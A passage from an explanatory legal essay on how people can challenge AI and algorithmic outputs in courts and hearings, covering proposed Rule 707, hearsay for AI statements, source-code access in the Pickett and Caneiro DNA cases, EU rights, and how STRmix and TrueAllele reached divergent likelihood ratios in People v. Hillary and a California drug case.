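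*Weber* suggests that the word "expert" matters less than what the expert knows. The expert who testified in that case knew about finance but could not explain Copilot, and cross-examining him revealed nothing about why it gave the answer it did. The redraft addresses this by requiring someone who can explain the system. But even the developers of a large language model usually can't trace how it reached a particular answer. Under the note, judges would usually exclude output from an unexplainable process unless an expert describes the training and shows a low error rate, for example through validation studies. In practice, either side's argument for admitting a language model's output would rest mainly on its validation, and the expert's main task would be to explain whether those tests fit the case.

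At the January 2026 hearings, one witness argued that the committee should write standards for "machine opinions" instead of making judges translate rules meant for people (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Hearing*, 2026). The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, resisted this because an expert who relied on AI would then face two sets of standards. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show that Rule 702's wording suits a machine.

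A firm rule can also help individuals because they know what they have to prove. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* predicted that Rule 707 would help white-collar defendants who want to answer the government with an AI-driven accounting analysis, since it would define how to get that analysis before a jury. These defendants can often afford the required proof, but few students or benefit claimants can.

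### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would close the gap differently, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them outside court if the point is to prove that it was true. The current definition covers only statements by people, so no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin stresses in his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), that his change would not exclude all AI statements, because the hearsay rules already contain a framework for deciding which to admit.

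Whether a rival output would be hearsay depends on what the student offers it to prove. If she offers "not flagged" to prove that she wrote the essay, she is relying on its truth, so it would be hearsay. It would probably still be hearsay if she offered it to show that the university's program made a mistake, because another program's contrary answer is informative only if it might be right. If she reruns the university's own program and gets a different answer, the inconsistency undermines that program whichever answer is correct, so the hearsay rule would not exclude the new answer. The rule also would not exclude the assigned book if a model had only led her to the quotations.

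Few of the many hearsay exceptions suit machines, because most assume a human speaker, as the Pace University law blog Haub Advocacy notes. The exception for excited utterances, for instance, rests on the idea that a person under shock has no time to invent a story, which doesn't apply to software. The Advisory Committee also thought hearsay law a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

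Existing hearsay exceptions might also favor the institution. Courts admit many records that an organization makes in the ordinary course of its work, and a university that scans every essay could argue that its detector's reports qualify. The student, however, ran her program because she was in a dispute. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's accident report as an ordinary business record because the railroad had made it chiefly for litigation. The student would therefore probably have to use the residual exception, which requires "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness". She would need much the same validation evidence to meet that standard as under Rule 702. She could also call an expert, who may rely on hearsay if others in the field reasonably would, but the expert's testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702.

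Bellin's proposal would therefore stop casual uses of a chatbot without requiring courts to define a new kind of expert evidence. It would be less helpful to a challenger whose rival model is good but has had little testing.

### When only one side can pass

The hardest problem for this view is that holding both sides to the same test can produce very unequal results. A crime laboratory may have run its software on hundreds of known samples, with the vendor's help. A defendant's expert may have a newer program but time to test it on only 30. The newer program could be more accurate and still fail the test, because the judge can't observe reliability directly and must rely on the proof offered. The jury would then hear only one program's answer and might reasonably, but wrongly, assume there was no other.

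Supporters reply that the test can also block an institution's tool, as it did when a New York judge excluded the prosecution's DNA software results in *People v. Hillary* (2016). A challenger can also use a rival output earlier, when the judge is deciding whether evidence is admissible. Under Rule 104(a), the judge is not bound by the evidence rules in making that decision, except those on privilege. The student could therefore show the judge her program's result as a reason to doubt the university's program, even if she could never show it to the jury. A judge who cares about error rates may give the result little weight, but it could support a request for more testing. A strict test also keeps a defendant from trying several unvalidated programs and showing the jury only the most helpful answer.

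In criminal cases, the US Constitution limits a court's power to exclude the defendant's evidence. The Supreme Court has held that a rule violates the right to present a defense if it infringes an important interest of the accused and is arbitrary or disproportionate to its purpose. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the Court struck down a state's blanket ban on hypnotically refreshed testimony from defendants. In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), it found that a state had violated due process, partly by using its hearsay rule to exclude another man's corroborated confessions to the crime. A defendant could cite *Chambers* if a hearsay rule for AI excluded a well-supported rival output.

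*Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006) is most relevant to an unequal contest. The state's courts had barred a defendant from presenting evidence that another man committed the murder because they considered the prosecution's forensic evidence so strong. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that a judge cannot tell how strong the defense evidence is by looking only at the prosecution's. By the same logic, a judge should not exclude a rival model just because the contested system has an impressive validation record.

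The right to present a defense does not excuse a defendant from showing that his evidence is reliable. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman whose urine had tested positive for methamphetamine wanted to introduce a polygraph test that had found no deception when he denied knowingly using drugs. A military rule banned all polygraph evidence, and the Court upheld the ban because scientists disagreed about whether polygraphs work. It noted that the airman could still tell his own story, and that the polygraph would only have supported his credibility. A rival DNA program concerns the physical evidence itself, so excluding its results might be harder to justify. A defendant would still have a weak claim without error rates for the program.

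Canadian law is somewhat more lenient toward defense evidence. Under *R. v. Seaboyer* (1991), a judge may exclude it only if its harm to the trial *substantially* outweighs its value, a protection that prosecution evidence does not get. But in *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the exclusion of a defense psychiatrist who relied on a physiological test to argue that the accused did not fit the likely offender's profile. The test missed about half of the offenders it was supposed to detect, so a negative result meant little. Canada has also been slower to write special rules for AI. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that new guidance for judges applies existing principles of reliability, weight and cross-examination. It deals mainly with faked recordings and leaves open how to treat two programs that disagree.

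### Hearings with looser rules

Many people who challenge an algorithm never appear before a court that applies Rule 702. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, agencies holding formal hearings may receive "any oral or documentary evidence", though they should exclude what is irrelevant or repetitive. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court let the government deny disability benefits based on written reports from doctors who did not testify, where the claimant had not used his right to subpoena them. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a job-market expert refused to hand over the private survey data behind her figures, and the Court declined to hold that such a refusal always makes the testimony inadequate.

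These looser rules make it easier for an individual to present a rival output, but they also let an agency rely on a program that nobody has validated. Requiring full proof from both sides would often hurt the individual more. The Justice Department's representatives told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that administrative judges see many people without lawyers, who are unlikely to have an expert and a validation study.

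An agency or university could instead apply the strict test to its own program before accusing anyone. It would use the program only after testing it on cases like those it decides, and would give the results to the person affected. A panel could then consider output that person offers from another program without requiring the same proof, and give it little weight if they can't show how often that program errs. This treats the two sides differently, but the institution chose its program, had time to test it and will use it on many people, whereas a student usually has one essay and a few weeks to respond.

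## The view that the contested system itself should be examined

Even a program with low error rates is sometimes wrong, and the rates don't show whether a particular student's essay is one of the mistakes. Some lawyers and computer scientists think she would learn more from examining the university's program than from running a different one. They want the people an algorithm affects to be able to check its data, test how it behaves and, where a lot is at stake, read its code.

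Proponents of this view argue that a second unexplained output adds little if the panel couldn't evaluate the first. But if the first output is wrong, the error has a specific cause, such as incorrect data, a coding mistake, or a poorly chosen setting like a cutoff that is too low. Someone with access to the system can find the cause and demonstrate it, for instance by correcting the data and rerunning the program. The panel then doesn't have to trust a rival program. On this reasoning, a challenger needs access to the contested system and tests of it more than a rival model.

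The argument's claim that every wrong result comes from a specific fault is doubtful. The hypothetical detector described earlier flags 4 of every 100 human-written essays even when it works as designed. A student among those four could study the program for a year without finding bad data, a bug or a setting that the university would want to change, so her drafts would help her more than the source code.

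### From cross-examination to testing

In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth compares software to a witness who never appears in court. The hearsay rule guards against absent speakers who lied, misremembered, saw badly or expressed themselves unclearly, and software carries similar risks. Its makers may have designed it to deceive, as Volkswagen did to cheat emissions tests, or they may have built it on a poor model of the problem. Questioning the person who ran the program exposes none of this. Roth would let the opposing party run the program before trial with different inputs and assumptions. She would also require the party relying on the program to hand over relevant earlier outputs, much as US prosecutors must hand over a human witness's earlier statements.

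Vendors often resist examination by calling their code a trade secret. The law professor Rebecca Wexler describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk. He found a wrong answer on the questionnaire behind his score, but he couldn't show how much it had affected the score because the vendor kept the weights secret. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that courts should not recognize a special trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. Trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing a company's work, and defendants are rarely competitors. Judges can also already reject irrelevant requests and order whoever receives the code to keep it confidential.

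Prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder based partly on results from TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the program's source code, but a California appeals court sided with the vendor in 2015 and blocked the order, according to Open Casebook's *Trustworthiness & Transparency*.

Wexler also worked with Rediet Abebe, Moritz Hardt and other computer scientists on *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), which proposes a way for defense lawyers to test a program's behavior. In outline, the procedure has four steps:

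1. The defense identifies features of the case that could affect accuracy, such as the number of people in a DNA mixture or the amount of DNA.
2. Its experts collect or create samples with known answers that cover a realistic range of those features.
3. They run the prosecution's program on the samples and count its errors.
4. They report how badly the program does in the worst part of that range, as well as its average.

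The last step matters because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate for some kinds of mixture. Suppose a program is wrong on 20 of 1,000 test mixtures, or 2 percent. If 40 of the mixtures came from close relatives and 10 of the errors were among those 40, the error rate for relatives is 25 percent. A defendant whose case involves a mixture from close relatives needs to know the 25 percent rate.

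Searching for a worst case can also mislead. If a program's true error rate is 2 percent everywhere and a lawyer checks 100 groups of 20 samples, about six of those groups will show an error rate of at least 10 percent by chance. A lawyer who finds a bad group should therefore repeat the test on fresh samples of the same kind before presenting the result to a judge.

### *Pickett* and the right to see the code

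The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, issued an important ruling in favor of access in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Conventional analysis linked him to DNA on a ski mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for that method. The prosecution then used TrueAllele, which also linked him to a revolver.

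TrueAllele's co-creator, Mark Perlin, testified for two days at a *Frye* hearing on whether the program was admissible. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code. Perlin replied that it ran to about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. His company offered to let an expert look at the code on a company computer, under video surveillance, taking notes only by hand. The expert would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. The defense's software expert, Nathan Adams, objected that he couldn't review the code rigorously without running it.

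The trial judge refused the request, and the appeals court reversed him. It held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" is entitled to the code under a protective order, along with the records of testing, bugs and changes. A judge deciding whether the need exists should consider:

- whether the request has a rational basis, including what the defense's experts say
- how specific the request is
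- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- any other facts particular to the case

The bug reports and change logs may be more useful than the code itself. An expert who knows which parts of a program have failed before can start there, so Perlin's figure of eight and a half years is a poor estimate of how long the work would take. The court also wanted penalties for leaks. Criminal Legal News lists these as license suspension, professional discipline and criminal contempt.

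Perlin pointed to more than thirty validation studies and publications, but the court was unimpressed because he or his company's staff had taken part in the studies. Upturn, a technology-policy group that filed a brief in the case, said the version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than any tested in the studies. The court gave weight to errors that reviewers had found in other DNA programs, including one developed by New York City's medical examiner. Adams had read that program's code and found that it did not carry out the method described in its validation studies.

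Some of this history is in dispute. STRmix (2021), the maker of TrueAllele's main competitor, objected that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software's record. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the court had relied on incorrect information. Even if the examples are accurate, a bug in one company's program is weak evidence of a bug in another's. But the argument for access is sound without the disputed examples, because a defendant shouldn't have to prove that errors exist before being allowed to look for them.

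### What access achieved in *Caneiro*

A New Jersey case soon showed what a defendant can do with the code once he gets it. Prosecutors accused Paul Caneiro of murdering his brother's family of four in 2018 and setting fire to their house. Two laboratories had used different versions of STRmix on the DNA evidence. The trial judge, Lemieux (2025), recounts the defense's examination in detail in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*.

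In May 2022 the court agreed to hold a hearing on STRmix and told the parties to draft a protective order, which they didn't agree on until August. Caneiro's lawyer expected the code review to take a day. Adams, again the defense's expert, spent three days on it that November and never got a working copy of the program to run. He said he had raised the problem with the developers' lawyers. The judge concluded that he had not asked for help, and noted that his report didn't appear until the following July. A second expert, Paul Martin, also had trouble, but he contacted the developers and got what he needed. Martin looked over both versions and examined a few parts closely, which was all the defense had hired him to do. He thought the code was professional and well written. His most concrete concern was that the older version lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the space allotted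 to them, but he didn't show that this had affected any result.

The judge refused to exclude the DNA evidence in March 2025, nearly three years after the court had agreed to the hearing. The delay came partly from late expert reports, and partly from a change in New Jersey's admissibility test and a dispute over whether to include the second version. A jury convicted Caneiro on every count in early 2026, and in April Lemieux (2026) denied his motion for a new trial in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*.

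The two reviews were too limited to show that STRmix has no serious bugs or that code review is useless. One reviewer couldn't run the program, and the other was paid for an overview. The judge thought code review was an uncertain way to find errors. He observed that a California criminalist had found three coding errors in STRmix by working through its calculations by hand, which is possible because the program can write out each step. He also wrote that tests on samples with known answers had uncovered every coding error so far. These two statements are consistent only if the hand calculations count as part of that testing.

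In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the defense argued that no defendant's code review, including its own, could replace independent verification, in which outsiders check at each stage that software does what its design requires (Lerer, 2025). Tamar Lerer, a public defender who had also argued *Pickett*, called STRmix a "safety-critical system", like aircraft control software, and wanted the court to hold it to the same engineering standards. The judge replied that a faulty autopilot can kill before anyone intervenes, whereas lawyers have a chance to challenge a DNA result before a jury hears it. That reply assumes that lawyers can find the fault, which was the point in dispute.

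### What an explanation can prove

Outside criminal courts, an institution is more likely to explain a decision than to disclose source code. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show why common kinds of explanation rarely justify reversing a decision.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. Suppose a lender's program refused an applicant but would have approved her if she had asked for €50 less. She may feel that two such similar requests deserve the same answer. Even if she is right, the error could be in approving the smaller loan rather than in refusing hers. There may also be no error, because any cutoff separates some applicants who are nearly identical.

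Another method, LIME, fits a simple approximation to the model around one applicant's case to show which factors pushed the result up or down. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This would mean that the model's estimates are off for some applicants like her, but the decision to refuse her may still be correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe the decision itself in a short formula. The lender approves if

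p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the information it holds about the applicant, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that someone with that information will repay, and τ is the cutoff. They leave τ alone, because how much risk to accept is the lender's choice, and ask what evidence should change the lender's mind by its own standards. They accept three kinds. The lender may have the wrong information, and correcting x̃ may change the result. It may have overlooked a fact that outweighs everything in x̃. Or other models may reach the opposite answer about this applicant although the data and theory support them just as well as p̂.

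This view also admits a rival system's output, but only under strict conditions. If a lender has no reason to prefer its own model to an equally good one that favors the applicant, it has no good reason to reject her. A student could use a free detector's result against the university's only if she could show that the evidence for her detector is as good as the evidence for the university's. A lender might object that equally good models often disagree about people near the cutoff, so having to approve everyone whom any of those models would approve would in effect make it accept more risk than it chose.

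### Rights to verify, test and compare

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, agrees that explanation is not enough and asks what procedure would be sufficient. An applicant who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows what happened but can't dispute it. Stewart argues that she should be able to check the data behind the score, submit altered inputs to see whether the outcome changes, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. She could do all this before going to court and without seeing the code.

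Testing a program with altered inputs can be decisive when the program is accused of using a forbidden factor. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, for automatically rejecting older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. According to the agency's complaint, one rejected applicant applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. Another hiring program's output would not have shown what iTutorGroup's software did with a birth date.

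The same test is less useful to someone who says the program got a fact wrong. If the student changes three sentences and the flag disappears, she has learned that the detector is sensitive to those changes, which is much like the counterfactual explanation that Freiesleben and colleagues consider weak. A student who did cheat could use the test to rewrite an essay until it passes. Stewart would reduce such risks by having licensed representatives run the tests in higher-risk cases.

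Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. The gap is weak evidence of how much access would help people who now lack it because, as Stewart acknowledges, stronger cases are more likely to gain access. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a case could be classed as having access because it was strong. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access, because US law shields platforms from liability for much of what users post.

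### What European law provides

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data that an organization holds about them. It also lets them get "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

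In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A university panel that weighs all the evidence probably falls outside Article 22, but one that approves every flag might not.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court considered a mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, although that is again a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.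 A European judge may therefore examine information that the challenger never sees, whereas under *Pickett* the challenger's own expert can examine it.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need. The rights to get a copy of one's data and to have mistakes corrected cover the first of Stewart's three demands fairly well. The GDPR does not expressly let anyone run tests on the system, and the privacy of other applicants restricts comparisons with them.

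Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even if a human made the final decision. It covers most credit scoring, but may not cover detectors of machine-written coursework, since the Act's list of high-risk uses mentions detecting prohibited behavior "during tests". The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in these fields to December 2, 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, people probably can't count on it before then.

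### Using a rival model to direct the examination

Defenders of rival models reply that a right of access is often worth little in practice. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI systems and found institutions restricting challenges, avoiding scrutiny and delaying. They chose well-documented disputes, so their work can't show how common these tactics are, but Chubbs did not get the code and Caneiro's challenge took years. A university panel usually has no power to make a software company disclose anything, while the student can run another detector in an afternoon.

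Code review is also better at finding departures from a design than at finding a bad design. Suppose a DNA program treats everyone in a mixture as unrelated when they are a father and his children. A reviewer comparing the code with its documentation would find that they match. A second program that allows for family ties might give a very different likelihood ratio within hours. The issue came up in *Caneiro*, where a defense expert, Keith Inman, testified that comparing someone with a mixture of his relatives' DNA can overstate the evidence against him. One of STRmix's developers, John Buckleton, testified that family relationships did not make the program less reliable. Running a second program could have shown how much allowing for family ties changed the result for each sample, though it wouldn't have settled which expert was right.

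Lemieux accepted that a second method can serve as a check. One laboratory's STRmix results for a pair of jeans from Caneiro's home agreed with the state police's earlier analysis, which was done without such software. But the DNA on the jeans was plentiful enough for a person to interpret unaided. Laboratories bought the software for faint or complicated mixtures, for which no manual result exists and another program may be the only quick comparison.

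A rival output can also help a challenger get access to the contested system. Under *Pickett*, a request for access should be specific and have a rational basis. If two programs agree on nine samples and differ on the tenth, a defendant can ask for the settings, logs and relevant code for the tenth, which is far less than all 170,000 lines of code. The student's list of highlighted quotations serves the same purpose outside court.

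With access, an expert who can run both programs can explain the disagreement by giving them the same data and changing one setting at a time until the answers converge. The parties can then argue about that setting, often with evidence that a judge can follow. But vendors don't want competitors to see their code. Even the protective order that Pickett's own lawyers proposed would have excluded anyone who develops competing software or has a financial interest in it. The people who understand the rival model best may therefore be barred from examining the contested system, and the defense may have to pay for a separate expert.

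This method depends on the two programs disagreeing. If both make the same mistake, as the contract models often did, the challenger has no disagreement to investigate and must rely on test cases similar to her own with known answers.

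## What it shows when two DNA programs disagree

STRmix and TrueAllele are the two most widely used programs for interpreting DNA mixtures in the United States. In at least two criminal cases, the lawyers had results from both programs for the same sample. In a New York murder case, STRmix's result implicated the defendant and TrueAllele's was inconclusive. In a California drug case, both results favored the defendant, but TrueAllele's was at least 50,000 times as strong.

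### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

A forensic laboratory examines only about twenty places in a person's genome, called loci, where a short sequence of DNA repeats a variable number of times. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent, and scientists label them by the number of repeats. Someone with 12 repeats on one chromosome and 15 on the other is a "12,15" at that locus.

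The laboratory copies the DNA at these loci many times, and a machine sorts the copies by length and produces a chart with a peak for each allele. The height of a peak, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), roughly tracks how much DNA of that type was in the sample. If one person left plenty of DNA, the chart has one or two tall peaks at each locus and an analyst can read it by eye.

Faint samples are much harder to interpret. Laboratories can now get a profile from a few skin cells, according to *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence* (Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chart becomes unreliable with so little DNA. A contributor's allele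 may fail to appear (*drop-out*), or a stray allele from elsewhere may appear (*drop-in*). The copying process also sometimes slips and produces *stutter*, a small extra peak that is usually one repeat shorter than the real one and can be mistaken for a second person's allele.

Probabilistic genotyping software allows for these problems by working with probabilities:

1. The laboratory discards peaks below its *analytical threshold*, the height under which it treats a signal as noise. An analyst also estimates how many people contributed.
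2. At each locus, the program considers the combinations of genotypes that the contributors could have had, such as a 12,15 with a 14,14.
3. It gives each combination a weight, which is the probability of getting peaks of these heights from people with those genotypes.
4. It adds up the weights on the assumption that the suspect contributed, which leaves only combinations that include his genotype. It then does the same on the assumption that he did not, using figures for how common each allele is in the population.
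5. Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio for that locus.
6. Multiplying the ratios for all the loci gives the figure that the laboratory reports.

Both programs randomly sample the possible combinations because there are too many to check in full, so two runs on the same data rarely give exactly the same number.

Multiplying the ratios is legitimate because the loci are far enough apart that, among unrelated people, someone's type at one locus barely helps predict their type at another. The real calculation is slightly more complicated, because the programs estimate some quantities, such as each person's share of the DNA, across all loci together. Multiplying also makes the final number very sensitive to small differences repeated across loci. A ratio of 1/2 is weak evidence at a single locus, but the same ratio at each of 21 loci multiplies to about 1 in 2 million.

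Small differences between programs multiply across loci in the same way. In the California case, STRmix's figure was 24 and TrueAllele's lowest was 1.2 million, which is 50,000 times as large. If the programs had differed by the same factor at all 21 loci, that factor would have been only about 1.67, since 1.67 to the 21st power is roughly 50,000.

### How a faint peak can reverse the result

Suppose one person left a trace of DNA, and the suspect's genotype at one locus is 12,15. At a threshold of 50 rfu, the chart has a single peak at this locus, at 12. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore peak heights and assume that each allele has a 50 percent chance of dropping out and that allele 12 has a frequency of 10 percent in the population.

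If the suspect left the DNA, his 12 appeared and his 15 dropped out. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If a stranger left the DNA, he may have had two 12s, as 1 percent of people do, and at least one of them would appear 75 percent of the time. Or he may have had one 12 and a different allele, as 18 percent of people do, and the 12 would appear while the other allele dropped out 25 percent of the time. The probability of seeing only a 12 is therefore 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.0525.

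The likelihood ratio is 0.25/0.0525, or about 4.8, in favor of the suspect having left the DNA.

Now the laboratory lowers the threshold to 30 rfu, and a peak of 40 rfu appears at 14, another allele with a frequency of 10 percent. The suspect has no 14. Drop-out is less likely at the lower threshold, say 20 percent. If the DNA is the suspect's, the 12 appeared, the 15 is still missing and the 14 is a stray peak. If such stray peaks turn up once in 200 samples, the probability of this result is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.0008. If the DNA is a stranger's, by far the most likely explanation is that the stranger has alleles 12 and 14, as 2 percent of people do, and both appeared. That gives 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128.

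The ratio is now 0.0008/0.0128, or 1/16. The same DNA that pointed weakly toward the suspect now points more strongly away from him.

The lower threshold uses more of the chart, but it isn't necessarily better. If stray peaks that faint turned up at this position once in ten samples, the ratio would be about 0.8 and the new peak would be almost useless as evidence. The laboratory can find out how often stray peaks occur only by testing samples whose contents it already knows.

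### *People v. Hillary*

In October 2011 somebody strangled a 12-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips, in his apartment in Potsdam, New York. Suspicion fell on Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with the family. Published accounts of the DNA evidence contradict each other. *TrueAllele® and STRmix™*, a thesis from the University of California, Davis, reports that STRmix excluded Hillary. The trial judge's ruling, *Decision & Order* (Catena, 2016), gives a different account.

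Police had collected dozens of DNA samples, and the State Police laboratory excluded Hillary from every one that allowed a comparison except a mixture scraped from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand. That mixture contained too little information to include or exclude him. Beginning in 2013, Cybergenetics, the maker of TrueAllele, analyzed the data for the laboratory, and Catena calls the results "inconclusive". Prosecutors charged Hillary in 2014 anyway. In November 2015 one of them emailed John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, to say that the minor contributor's alleles were consistent with the defendant and to ask for a statistical weight.

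The ruling gives no figure for STRmix, but the prosecution wanted the jury to hear the result and Hillary wanted it kept out. The developer's own account, STRmix's *Ruling*, gives a likelihood ratio of 526,000 in favor of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000. The thesis therefore has the results backwards, since STRmix's included Hillary and TrueAllele's neither included nor excluded him.

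"Inconclusive" may understate the gap between the two programs' results. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, quote a 2014 email from TrueAllele's co-creator, Mark Perlin, about several runs of the program. Perlin wrote that at best the loci had canceled out and that the total was most often negative, though he allowed that the suspect might have supplied 1 to 5 percent of the DNA. By the day of the verdict the company, Cybergenetics, was less cautious, claiming in *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) that using all the data "showed he wasn't there".

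Catena excluded the STRmix result because the State Police laboratory had never validated the program on its own samples. He accepted that scientists generally regarded STRmix as reliable, which satisfied New York's *Frye* test. He mentioned the TrueAllele result only as background, and the disagreement between the programs did not decide the motion.

STRmix needs six settings describing the laboratory that produced the data, and Buckleton had to piece them together. He used State Police data on one type of stutter although, by his own testimony, it "did not serve the purpose". He set the drop-in rate to zero, and Catena noted that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton was open about all this and called his approach the "next best practice". His employer, the New Zealand research institute ESR, had validated STRmix, but on data from its own laboratory. Prosecutors asked Catena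 to reconsider in September, but he refused and acquitted Hillary later that month.

A dispute about the threshold lay behind the question of validation. Buckleton used 50 rfu, the State Police's validated figure. At that threshold, according to STRmix, eleven alleles across three tests of the sample matched Hillary and none were left unexplained. In *STRmix v. Buckleton*, a memo written a month before the ruling, Perlin (2016) replied that the chart also had peaks between 30 and 50 rfu that could not be Hillary's, and that STRmix would exclude him at 30 rfu. This is the same problem as in the toy locus, here in a murder case. Perlin sells the competing program, and the court made no finding on his claim.

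The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology was better placed to judge the science because it had no product to sell. PCAST (2017) found that published tests supported this kind of software for mixtures of three people if the person of interest supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. The fingernail sample had only two contributors, but Hillary's supposed share was about 1 percent. Neither program had much of a public record on samples like that, so no one could tell from the disagreement which result deserved more trust.

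### The California drug case

In the California case, the defendant relied on the software and the prosecution attacked it, the reverse of the usual roles. He faced drug charges and asked for DNA tests on two drug packages, both of which had mixtures from two people. On one of them, a plastic bag, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favor of his not having contributed. TrueAllele's figure ranged from 1.2 million to 16.7 million in the same direction, depending on which population's allele frequencies it used.

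Prosecutors asked for a *Daubert* hearing to try to suppress the DNA evidence. Kalafut and colleagues believe no prosecutor had tried this before with results from such software. Prosecutors also retained William Thompson, an academic who had long criticized how laboratories interpret DNA. In *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023), Thompson says he answered their questions but never testified or wrote a report. The judge never ruled on the motion. Prosecutors dropped the more serious charge, and the court accepted the defendant's plea in March 2023.

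Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the two results locus by locus. He traced the gap to the thresholds, small differences in the statistical models, different estimates of how much DNA each person had left, and what he called an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. In his view, the case shows that this kind of analysis rests on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

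People connected with both programs wrote replies. Buckleton, whose employer makes STRmix, co-wrote the letter by Kalafut and colleagues. Perlin, who owns the company behind TrueAllele, co-wrote the *Commentary on* Thompson's article (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024). Thompson has no program to sell, but he had worked for the side that wanted the evidence excluded. Both groups correctly point out that the two results agree about the defendant, but the results would leave a judge in very different positions. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 10 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the bag. A likelihood ratio of 1/24 would lower the probability to about 29 percent, which is still a real possibility. A ratio of 1 in 1.2 million would lower it to about 1 in 120,000.

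Both letters also attribute the gap to the input data. The laboratory's threshold of 40 rfu left STRmix with 24 peaks across 14 of the 21 loci and none at the other seven. TrueAllele used ten peaks per locus, or 210 in all. The explanation is more believable because competitors have little reason to agree with each other. But it also suits them both, because neither program is at fault if the inputs account for the whole gap.

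Each group tested the explanation by running STRmix again on the same sample. Kalafut and colleagues ran it once at 25 rfu and once assuming three contributors, and Perlin and colleagues ran it at 10, 20 and 90 rfu.

| Program and settings | Peaks used | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 11 | 1/3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 rfu (the laboratory's result) | 24 | 1/24 |
| STRmix, 25 rfu | not reported | 1/125,000 |
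| STRmix, 20 rfu | 38 | 1/30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | 54 | 1/4.8 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu, three contributors | not reported | 1/4 |
| TrueAllele | 210 | 1/1.2 million |

Most of the gap disappeared when STRmix was rerun with more of the chart, which supports the main point. Perlin and colleagues also say that more data gave more information, but the information doesn't rise steadily in their own results. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and made the exclusion about six times weaker. STRmix gave a stronger exclusion with 38 peaks than TrueAllele did with 210. Faint peaks can count for or against a match, and some may be noise. Of the eleven alleles that Kalafut and colleagues found between 25 and 40 rfu, four matched the defendant and seven did not.

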